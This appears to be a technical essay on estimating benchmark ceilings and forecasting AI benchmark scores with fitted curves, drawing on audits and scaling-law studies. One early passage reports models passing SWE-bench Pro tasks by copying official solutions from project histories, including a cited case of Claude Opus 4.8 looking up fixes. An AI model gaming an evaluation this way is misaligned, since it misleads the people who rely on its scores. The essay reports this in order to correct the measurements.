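OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

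The best published score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 28% of them. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105, or 42%. These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task, which is unlikely, so the real numbers are probably higher.

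Overly lenient tests are part of the explanation. If the hidden tests check only half of the requirements in the description, an incomplete solution can pass. This fault raises scores, so subtracting the share of such tasks from 100% wrongly lowers the ceiling. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Counting only the other faults raises the ceiling from 65.9% to 75.3% for the engineers and from 72.6% to 76.7% for the agents.

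Much of the apparent disagreement between the audits is about which faults to include. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post based on its author's independent check of the whole benchmark, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Without the lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts come to 23% and 25%, close to the upper end of that range.

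The record score of 80.3% is still four to five points above both corrected ceilings, so lenient tests can't explain all of the passes. Models can also pass by copying the official solutions from the projects' stored histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models did this.

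Researchers at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed (Hyrax, 2026). When they blocked access to the histories and restricted the internet, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The tasks with looked-up fixes account for 55 points of the first score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of them anyway. This evidence is second-hand, reported by a software vendor, and Cursor has a competing model of its own.

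### Using an audit to set a ceiling

Suppose 25% of a benchmark's tasks have faults that block correct solutions. The ceiling is 75% if models never pass these tasks, 80% if they pass 20% of them, and 90% if they pass 60%. An audit measures the share of faulty tasks, e, but usually not the rate at which models pass them, q, so it is consistent with a range of ceilings. The ceiling must be at least as high as the best score achieved without copying or memorised answers.

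q may also change over time. Newer models may have seen more of the public code and discussion that a benchmark is drawn from, and a rule change, such as cutting off internet access, can lower q immediately. A benchmark's ceiling can therefore move even when its questions stay fixed, and then no single S-curve with a constant upper limit describes all its scores.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by leaving out the faulty questions and using a ceiling of 100% for the rest. On the cleaned version of SVAMP, OpenAI's o1 answered all 273 questions correctly. Leaving questions out requires each model's result on every question, and sometimes new runs. When only the grader or answer key is wrong, the models' old answers can be marked again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which a grader was at fault and Epoch AI could do this. When the wording of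 a question changes, the old models have to answer it again. If they are no longer available, the forecaster has to rescale their old scores with an uncertain ceiling.

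## Can the ceiling be estimated from the scores themselves?

An audit often leaves a range of possible ceilings, so a forecaster may prefer to estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the scores and seeing where it flattens. Scores flatten at the lower of two limits, the benchmark's own ceiling and the highest score that a particular model can reach with a particular training method, however much compute it gets. The curve looks the same in both cases, so the fitted asymptote could reflect either limit.

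Suppose a benchmark has a ceiling of 95%, and a training method levels off at 65%. A perfect fit to that method's scores gives an asymptote of 65%, which is correct for the method but 30 points below the benchmark's ceiling.

### One test, several asymptotes

Much of the evidence on fitted asymptotes comes from reinforcement learning, where developers can test the same model many times as training continues. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate (the share of its answers that were correct) on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They measured compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, and fitted the formula

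R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the asymptote. The model has made half its eventual gain after M GPU-hours, and a larger exponent B makes the rise steeper.

The formula describes one model with one set of training data. The table shows how A changed when the researchers altered the training but kept the same kind of test. The batch size is the number of answers the model learns from in each update.

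| Training run | Asymptote A | Midpoint M (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, batch size 768 | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Same model, batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Same model, batch size 768, longer answers allowed | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

In an earlier version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the asymptote A from 52% to 61%. None of these changes altered the problems' difficulty or the answer key, so the lower asymptotes are limits of the training method. The Scout run shows that the test's own ceiling is at least about 70%.

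Confusing the two limits would badly distort a forecast. If a forecaster took 61% as the test's ceiling, a model scoring 60% would have a logit of 4.1 and seem close to the highest possible score. With a ceiling of 71%, its logit is 1.7. Scout's later scores exceed 61%, so they would have no logit under the lower ceiling.

### How far ahead the tests looked

Khatri and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to the first part of a run and then continuing training. The later scores closely followed the predictions. Their published values of A, B and M also show how much of the total gain, A − R₀, each model had made by the end of the fitted data.

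| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Gain made by then | Tested up to (GPU-hours) | Gain made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, batch size 2,048 | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, batch size 768 | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |

In the longest run, the predicted rise between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours was at most about 3 points. For Scout it was at most 6. These held-out tests show that a sigmoid can predict the last few points of a run whose curve has already begun to flatten, but not that it can predict where a curve will end from the first half alone, which is what forecasters of future models usually need.

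The estimate of A was stable in the longest run. Fits ending at 50,000 GPU-hours gave 64.5% whether they started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. Three separate runs of the standard method gave values within 1.5 points of their centre, so the researchers adopted an error margin of 2 points. Their search allowed only values of A between 45% and 80%, but the best value was well inside that range.

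A power law did much worse on the same run. Khatri and colleagues fitted

R = A − D/C^B,

where D is a constant. Using the scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, they got an asymptote of 100%. Starting at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 74%. The power law gave the right answer only when they fitted it to a late stretch of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

The reason is that a power law of this kind can only rise more and more slowly on a logarithmic compute axis, while the scores in this run rose faster and faster until about 11,000 GPU-hours. The power law that best fits such data has a small exponent, so it is almost straight and its limit is far above the scores. According to the fitted sigmoid, the model had made 85% of its gain by 30,000 GPU-hours and 95% by 60,000. In that range the sigmoid is close to a power law, so the two formulas agree. The power law therefore gave a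 good estimate of the asymptote only once the scores had nearly reached it.

This comparison favours the logistic curve over a power law, but not over other sigmoids. A Gompertz curve approaches its limit more slowly relative to its early rise, so fitting one to the same scores would probably have given a higher limit.

### A stable asymptote in self-play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) fits the same formula to a different kind of training. In its version of self-play, one copy of a model invents practice problems, a second tries to solve them, and a third rates how useful and clearly stated they are. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 mathematical statements as possible, with a computer program checking each proof. The score was the share of statements the model had proved at least once so far, and the measure of compute was the number of answers it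 had generated.

To test the fit, the researchers fitted a curve to each of 100 random halves of the data. The standard deviation of the asymptote was only 1.1%, and they concluded that differences between methods smaller than this should be interpreted cautiously.

This check measures the effect of noise in individual points, but it is a weak test of extrapolation because a random half of the points still extends to the end of the run. In a second check, which is closer to a forecast, Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the data, and the asymptote fell by 1.6%. One would expect a fall from Modis's warning that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. But removing 30% of a run shortens it by only about 0.15 orders of magnitude, so even this check tests extrapolation only over a very short range.

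That shift is large enough to matter when comparing methods. The fitted asymptote was 67.1% when the third copy rated the practice problems and 65.5% without the ratings. This difference is larger than the 1.1% margin but about the same size as the change from removing the end of the run. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was clearer, with an asymptote 7% higher on the same statements.

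The comparison also shows that the plateau of ordinary reinforcement learning was not the limit of the problem set. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 statements unproved after 4 million generated answers, and self-play had proved almost 10% of those after 8 million. The ceiling remains unknown, because the researchers removed statements that another model rated unprovable but kept those it rated uncertain.

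The choice of score also makes the ceiling harder to estimate. A statement counts as solved after a single success, so even a model that had stopped learning would eventually prove every statement it had any chance of proving. The curve can therefore keep rising slowly long after it looks flat. Bailey and colleagues say that nobody can observe the true asymptote, and they use the fitted one as an additional measure, not as a substitute for long runs.

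### When a straight line fits as well

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used shorter runs, and its fits were less conclusive. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to scores from the first 200 training steps, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

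Over the first 200 steps, the two shapes were hard to tell apart. The study compared them on five benchmarks for each run, and in three of the ten cases the line fitted slightly better, although it has two adjustable parameters and the sigmoid has three. (The sigmoid can lose because the researchers fixed its starting level at the score of the untrained model.)

A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, which explains why a straight line can fit the scores equally well. Between 20% and 80% of the total gain, the curve departs from the straight line joining those two points by at most 1.7% of the gain. For a model that will eventually gain 20 points, the difference is at most about a third of a point, which ordinary noise in benchmark scores can easily hide. A line has no asymptote, so scores that both shapes fit equally well can't show that a plateau exists, let alone where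 it is.

Over the extra 150 steps, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line. The run with programming problems levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted it better on the mathematics tests, the planning test ACPBench, and the average of all the benchmarks. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. The study used benchmarks that often differed from the training material, whereas Khatri and colleagues tested on problems similar to the training problems. This makes forecasting harder but closer to what benchmark forecasters do.

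### What the fitted numbers mean

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* warns against taking the parameters of these curves literally. If the asymptote is wrong, so is the midpoint, which isn't an observed point at which progress begins to slow.

The exponent B doesn't measure the rate of progress by itself, because the slope at the midpoint also depends on the total gain. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, B was 0.54 for the mathematics-only run and 1.00 for the run that included programming, but the mathematics-only run had the larger total gain. At their midpoints, the two curves rise by 7.6 and 8.6 points per order of magnitude of compute, so the slopes differ much less, proportionally, than the exponents do.

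The asymptotes can be even more misleading, as four of the fits show. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Benchmark and training | Compute measured in | Starting score | Score at step 200 | Fitted asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics only | GPU-hours | 75.5% | 87.4% | 100% |
| MATH500, with programming | GPU-hours | 75.5% | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, with programming | GPU-hours | 29.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% |
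| LiveCodeBench, with programming | Training steps | 29.4% | 36.7% | 38.0% |

The two MATH500 runs had scores less than a point apart at step 200, but their fitted asymptotes differ by almost 10 points. The first run's asymptote is exactly 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed, so it reflects that limit more than the data. This run's midpoint was also near the end of the fitted range. As the earlier comparison of ceilings showed, a higher asymptote with a later midpoint can produce almost the same scores in that case.

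The last two rows use the same run and scores. Later steps take more GPU-hours than earlier ones because the model writes longer answers, so the two compute axes differ slightly. This difference moved the asymptote from 48.5% to 38.0%.

Extending the run to step 350 may not show which fit is right, because the GPU-hour fit predicts about 38.6% there and the step fit predicts 37.4%. That 1.2-point gap is small for a noisy programming test, even though the asymptotes are more than 10 points apart. At ten times the compute of the first 200 steps, the predictions are about 43% and 38%. A successful forecast at twice the compute therefore supports a curve's short-range predictions but may not confirm its asymptote.

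This example also shows that any rule about how much of the curve a forecaster needs to see is circular, because that fraction depends on the estimated ceiling. At step 200, the model had made 38% of its eventual gain according to the first LiveCodeBench fit and 85% according to the second. If the fitted asymptote is too low, an unfinished run will look nearly finished.

### A term for the benchmark's ceiling

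A forecaster could instead add a term for faulty questions. Krajewski and colleagues did this in Appendix L of their December 2025 paper, replacing their usual 100% ceiling with an explicit lower one.

Their main formula sets −ln s equal to a quantity that shrinks as a power of compute. The simplest way to lower the ceiling of such a formula is to add a constant, E, to that quantity. As the original quantity approaches zero, the score approaches exp(−E), which is 95.1% when E = 0.05.

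As with a logistic curve, early scores give little information about this limit. When the shrinking quantity is 0.70, adding a constant of 0.05 lowers the score from 49.7% to 47.2%, and a 7% increase in the shrinking quantity would lower it as much. When the shrinking quantity has fallen to 0.05, adding the constant lowers the score from 95.1% to 90.5%, and the shrinking quantity would have to double to have the same effect. Scores from strong models therefore help a lot in estimating E.

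Even a precise estimate of E wouldn't identify the cause of the plateau. A model's scores would level off in the same way whether it never learned to answer 5% of the questions or 5% of the answer key was wrong. To interpret E as the share of faulty questions, a forecaster needs an audit or a reason to believe the model would eventually solve all the sound ones.

### Does MMLU-Pro level off near 95%?

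*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) claims that MMLU-Pro scores are approaching a limit near 95%, and concludes that building larger models now brings rapidly diminishing returns. Its graph shows models from many developers, but Shukla anchored the sigmoid to only two, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Two points can't determine an asymptote, as the earlier example with three ceilings showed. If we ignore guessing and the two models scored 55% and 88%, logistic curves with ceilings of 90%, 95% and 100% would predict scores of 89.9%, 94.2% and 97.8% for a model with ten times the compute of the stronger one.

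Shukla supplied the missing information by taking an exponent of 0.34 from the Chinchilla paper and using it for compute. But in Chinchilla's loss formula, 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is only about 0.154. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 54% with an exponent of 0.34, but by 30% with 0.154. A curve based on the larger exponent will tend to flatten too soon.

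The uncertainty band around the curve doesn't correct for this. Shukla varied the exponent by 25%, giving a range of about 0.26 to 0.42, which excludes 0.154. The band also leaves out uncertainty about the two models' compute, their scores and the shape of the curve. Shukla tried other shapes, including the Gompertz, and took their agreement at high compute as a sign of robustness, but these curves aren't independent evidence because they share the same two anchors and borrowed exponent.

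The reported figures don't even imply a limit of 95%. According to Shukla, the curve reaches 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP, where it is rising by about 12 points per order of magnitude, and the rate falls by a factor of 3.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. Adding up all the remaining gains gives

12 / ln 3.6 ≈ 9.4 points,

so the curve should level off near 99%. Shukla also says that it reaches 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is still rising by about 3 points per order of magnitude at 10²⁶, which would be impossible if 95% were its limit.

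MMLU-Pro's true ceiling could still be near 95%, since some of its questions may be faulty. But Shukla's calculation uses no information about faulty questions, so it can't show whether a ceiling comes from flaws in the test or from a limit on language models. The two anchors show only that the model with more compute scored higher.

### When a fitted asymptote deserves trust

A fitted asymptote is most credible when all the scores come from one model trained with one unchanged method, and when the run continues well past the bend. The fit alone can't show that the run has gone that far, because of the circularity described above. A forecaster can test this by refitting the curve with the data ending at several earlier points. If the asymptote rises each time later data are added, the fit is following the latest scores, as in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic. The asymptote is much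 more credible if it stays the same while compute grows several times over.

The estimate should also stay about the same under changes unrelated to the true limit, such as measuring compute in steps instead of GPU-hours, repeating the run, or using another sigmoid. If reasonable choices give asymptotes of 38% and 48.5%, the forecaster should report that range. A fitted asymptote at the edge of its allowed range should not count as an estimate.

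The longest run from Khatri and colleagues meets most of these conditions, though they didn't test other sigmoids. Its asymptote of 64.5%, give or take 2 points, is a reasonable estimate of the ceiling for that model and training method on problems of that kind. The estimate may not hold for other benchmarks. In the same study, models trained with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising.

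Even an excellent fit gives only a lower bound on the benchmark's own ceiling, because another method may score higher. This matters most for graphs that combine models from many developers. Each model has its own training method and possibly its own limit, so there may be no single plateau to estimate. A forecaster who needs a ceiling for such a graph should take it from an audit of the questions.

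## Which curve best predicts larger models in one training series?

The cleanest test of a curve uses models that one team trained by a single recipe, because they differ in little except compute. A forecaster fits the curve to the smaller models and compares its predictions with the scores of the larger ones. In the most thorough test of this kind, two quite different curves predicted scores with an average error of two to three points, at up to seven times the compute of the fitted models. Forecasts for models with even more compute have been accurate on some benchmarks and missed by ten points or more on others, especially when the small models scored close to chance.

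### The broken power law

A pure power law is a straight line on a graph of log error against log compute. Benchmark errors often bend on such a graph, because they stay flat while models are guessing and only then begin to fall. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one join, which they call a break, it is

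y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is the error, and x can be compute, model size or the amount of training data. The constant a is the error that remains however large x becomes, and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at x = d. Far below it, the bracket is close to 1, so y − a falls as x^(−c₀). Far above it, the last factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so y − a falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). The constant f determines how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket with its own c, d and f.

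Suppose models guess on a four-option test, with an error of 75%, until the error starts to fall around 10²³ FLOP (a = 0, b = 0.75, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 0.5, d = 10²³). At 10²³ FLOP, the error is 70% if f = 0.2, 53% if f = 1, and 37.5% if f = 2. By 10²⁵ FLOP, the error is about 7% on all three curves.

Caballero and colleagues point out that the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a close fit proves little. They therefore tested how well it extrapolated. On a public collection of results, it gave the best predictions for 75% of 20 language tasks and 69% of 72 image-recognition tasks.

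Only ten of the 20 language tasks use benchmark scores. The others measure loss in language modelling or translation. The broken power law was best on seven of those ten benchmark tasks. All ten use a model with 262 million parameters, and the x-axis is the amount of training data, so they don't directly test forecasts for larger models.

The four rival formulas were all variants of the power law, and none was labelled a logistic curve. But one of them is closely related to it. If e is the error at chance level, this formula can be written as

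(y − a) / (e − y)^α = b·x^(−c).

When α = 1, the left side is the score's distance from the ceiling divided by its distance from chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the logit with its sign reversed, so the formula is a logistic curve in log x. The broken power law beat the more flexible version, in which α can vary, on eight of the ten benchmark scores, although some margins were tiny. A plain logistic has one fewer constant and might have extrapolated better or worse.

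The broken power law also contains the logistic as a special case. Setting c₀ = 0 and f = 1/c₁ gives

y = a + b / (1 + (x/d)^c₁),

which is the curve with f = 2 in the example. A forecaster who fits a logistic therefore assumes that the error starts out flat, and that its final rate of decline determines how gradual the bend is. The broken power law estimates both from the data, which requires six constants instead of four.

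### Caballero's objection to sigmoids

Ethan Caballero, the reader who objected to Finnveden's sigmoids, claimed that sigmoids don't extrapolate neural network performance accurately and recommended the broken power law instead.

Finnveden replied that, for his graphs, this would roughly mean plotting the logarithm of the gap between each score and the maximum, finding the most recent points that lay close to a line, and extending that line. He thought his data were much too noisy for this. He suggested that a more practical version would be to fit a power law to all the scores above about 50%.

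Ignoring the lower half of the curve implies that how fast models first improve on guessing doesn't help predict how fast they later approach the maximum. Finnveden found this plausible, though it contradicts the symmetry of the logistic curve.

The two approaches can give very different forecasts. Take again the invented benchmark on which models score 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 70% at 10²⁵. The remaining error falls from 50% to 30%, so a power law multiplies it by 0.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. Reaching 95% then takes

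ln(0.30/0.05) / ln(1/0.6) = 3.5

more orders of magnitude, which puts the target at 10^28.5 FLOP. The logistic forecast was 10^27.5, about a tenth as much.

This example also supports Finnveden's worry about noise. If the stronger model had scored 72%, a difference of one standard error on a 500-question test, the power-law forecast would fall by a factor of 3.4 and the logistic forecast by a factor of 2.3. His simplified version does leave out the full formula's ability to fit a gradually changing slope and continue the change. Caballero answered by pointing to the fitting instructions in his paper, but those can't add information that noisy scores lack.

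The formula also can't predict a break that hasn't begun. Caballero and colleagues could predict how well a small model would learn to add four-digit numbers only when the fitted points included training sets of at least 720 examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that when the known part of a curve is flat, the model may have stopped improving or may not have started yet. They trained a network on artificial curves to predict a range of outcomes instead of a single line, but they built in the assumption that a falling curve has no more breaks ahead, because they considered such breaks too hard to predict.

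Caballero's later work narrows the disagreement. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to several inputs, such as model size and data, and treat the error of random guessing as a separate limit. In the simplest case, with one input and no further breaks, their formula becomes

y = a + 1 / (x^c/b + 1/g),

where g is the error of random guessing above a. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by g gives a + g/(1 + (g/b)·x^c), another logistic curve in log x. So Caballero's own formula now allows a model to rise from chance along a logistic. What remains in dispute is whether forecasters should also allow later changes of slope.

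### Apple's training runs

Krajewski and colleagues provide the most direct test on benchmark scores. They ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% general web pages, 15% computer code and 10% mathematics. For the main comparison they used 20 training tokens per parameter, close to the ratio recommended in the Chinchilla paper.

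They fitted two formulas to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The first formula was their power law for log accuracy, which is the Gompertz curve and has two constants to estimate once chance level and the ceiling are fixed. The second was the broken power law with one break, which has six. The table gives each formula's average error on the held-out runs, in percentage points.

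| Benchmark | What it tests | Gompertz | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (easy part) | School science | 1.86 | 5.55 |
| ARC (hard part) | School science | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.19 | 3.63 |
| WebQuestions | General knowledge | 1.66 | 0.33 |
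| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.59 | 4.24 |
| LAMBADA | Supplying the last word | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.59 | 8.07 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 2.03 | 2.54 |

The Gompertz curve has the lower average error, but each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks. Their median errors are almost identical, at 1.7 points for the Gompertz and 1.6 for the broken power law. The averages differ because the broken power law's worst misses were larger. This is a common risk with flexible formulas, because the extra constants can fit noise in the scores. When Krajewski and colleagues moved the boundary between fitted and held-out runs, the Gompertz curve was again more stable on most benchmarks.

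Apple's test didn't include a plain logistic curve in compute, and its 6.7-fold extrapolation in compute might have been too short to distinguish one from the Gompertz. On the invented benchmark with scores of 50% and 70%, extending both curves that far gives 82.5% for the logistic and 81.4% for the Gompertz. The gap of 1.1 points is smaller than the average error in Apple's test.

Krajewski and colleagues also wrote a version of the law that separates model size N from training tokens D,

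−ln s = A/N^α + B/D^β.

They tested it on runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and on runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried, and the average error was 1.8 points. Forecasters can use this version for models trained on much more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount, as many recent models are.

The training text limits how widely these curves apply. When the researchers trained a second series only on C4, a collection of web pages, the formula still fitted eight of the benchmarks well, but the models stayed at chance on mathematics and programming. The largest run in the main series used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

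### Predicting loss first

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict much further ahead with a two-stage fit. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

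The first stage predicts task loss, the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, from model size and data with a formula like Chinchilla's. The second stage converts task loss to accuracy with a logistic curve. This stage can use about 1,400 measurements because the researchers also tested the small models partway through training. They added one artificial point, 100% accuracy at zero loss, to prevent a poor fit when the small models were still weak. This point pulls the fitted ceiling towards 100%.

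The next table compares the predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model with its actual scores.

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC (easy part) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
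| ARC (hard part) | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

The MMLU prediction is very close for a model that used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. On ARC, errors from the two stages added up. For ARC-Challenge, the harder set, the first stage predicted a loss 9.4% too high, and the second stage would have predicted an accuracy 5.5% too low even from the true loss. Together, these errors made the predicted accuracy 17.5% too low.

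A forecaster can partly foresee such failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second stage's error for the 7-billion-parameter target. Cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the target's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

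It is less clear whether predicting loss first helps. Bhagia and colleagues merged the two stages into one formula with seven constants, which did worse than the two-stage fit on four of the eight tests. Its relative error for the smaller target averaged 6.8%, against 5.9% for the two-stage fit. Using loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss would have cut the two-stage average to 3.0%. They still preferred task loss because it was best on MMLU, the test they cared about most. A forecaster choosing before seeing the target's scores couldn't have used that comparison.

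Krajewski and colleagues reached a firmer conclusion against two-stage fits. They got these averages in a separate comparison on their own models, with the same 6 × 10²¹ FLOP limit for fitting.

| Method | Fit to the smaller models (R²) | Error on larger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 0.986 | 1.5 |
| Broken power law | 0.993 | 2.0 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 0.943 | 4.4 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 0.974 | 4.7 |

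The two-stage logistic explains 97% of the variation in the scores it was fitted to (R² = 0.97), but its error on the larger models is three times that of the Gompertz curve. Averaged across benchmarks, the direct fits are closer to the training data than the two-stage fits. Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-stage fits were often closer, which may be true of single benchmarks. The broken power law fits best but predicts slightly worse than the Gompertz curve, which also suggests that a close fit is a poor guide to forecast accuracy.

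The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Apple's direct curve has two constants and the merged formula has seven, so the teams tested very different alternatives to a two-stage fit. Apple also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, so compute determined both model size and data. The OLMo targets had about 380 and 570 tokens per parameter, while the ladder models had at most 200. When the ratio varies, two models with equal compute can have different losses, which a curve in compute alone can't account for.

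### When small models score almost nothing

All these methods need small models that score above chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tried to get useful information from models that don't. Its main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP solved 0.5% to 2% of the problems, and the largest solved 25.9%.

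The researchers gave the models adjustable amounts of help. They could show the beginning of a worked solution, or show all of it with some words hidden. Alternatively, a stronger "teacher" model that had seen the solution could influence the choice of each next word. They then fitted one curve to the scores at every level of help:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + exp(−(β₁x + β₂H + β₃)))).

Here x is log compute and H is the amount of help. The curve is logistic between a lower limit L and an upper limit A, with a flat floor at F that lets scores stay level until a model is strong enough to improve.

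The formula adds the effects of help and compute, so one can substitute for the other. If β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 6, raising H by 0.5 adds 3 to the sum, as much as multiplying compute by 100. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and given that much help should therefore score the same as an unaided model trained with 10²² FLOP. This means the scores of small models with help trace the curve that larger models should follow without it, and setting H to zero in the formula gives the forecast.

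With the teacher's help, a fit to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the score at 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points. A plain logistic fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the three smallest models, the plain logistic predicted too high a score, as one would expect if near-zero scores barely constrain the curve.

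They also tested families of finished models from Alibaba and Google, using the number of parameters instead of compute. A plain logistic fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score near 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. The average of two hinted forecasts was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

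These comparisons somewhat favor the new method. The researchers left out cases in which every model in a family scored above zero, which is where a plain logistic should do best. The hinted curve also has a floor and adjustable limits, while the plain one has to run from 0% to 100%, so some of the improvement may come from the curve's shape rather than the hints.

The forecasts are also sensitive to chance differences between training runs. The team trained up to three models at each compute level, with different random starting values, and averaged their scores. With only one model per level, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. In the teacher version, the upper limit A reflects the teacher's score when it is given the solution. This hardly affects a forecast of 26%, but it would affect a forecast near the ceiling.

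Forecasters can also replace accuracy with a smoother measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates such measures with a power law. On AIME, its noisiest benchmark, the error was about three times the average for the other four. Forecasters still have to convert the measure into a benchmark score, so they still need the second stage of a two-stage fit.

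### How far the predictions reached

The tests differ greatly in how far they extrapolate, as the following table shows. The extrapolation distance is the compute of the largest predicted model divided by the compute of the largest model used to fit the curve.

| Test | Largest fitted run (FLOP) | Distance | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, Gompertz | 6 × 10²¹ | 6.7 times | 2.0 |
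| Krajewski and colleagues, broken power law | 6 × 10²¹ | 6.7 times | 2.5 |
| Bhagia and colleagues, two-stage | 2 × 10²¹ | 200 times | 4.2 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | 10²⁰ | 1,000 times | Under 3 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, plain logistic | 10²⁰ | 1,000 times | 13 |

These errors can't be used to rank the curves, because they come from different benchmarks and models. Apple's figures average 12 benchmarks and the two-stage figure averages eight, while both figures at 1,000 times come from one model's score on one test. Caballero and colleagues' results aren't in the table because their main comparison used the amount of training data. They also report successful predictions at more than ten times the scale of the fitted points, including some for GPT-3's scores, and one prediction at more than 100,000 times.

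Forecasting saturation requires extrapolating both far beyond existing models and up to high scores. Finnveden's 95% milestone, for instance, was about three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. In the tests at 200 and 1,000 times, the target models scored at most 87%, so these tests provide little evidence about the last part of the curve, where the logistic, the Gompertz and the power law differ most in the compute they predict for a given score.

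### Benchmarks without a usable trend

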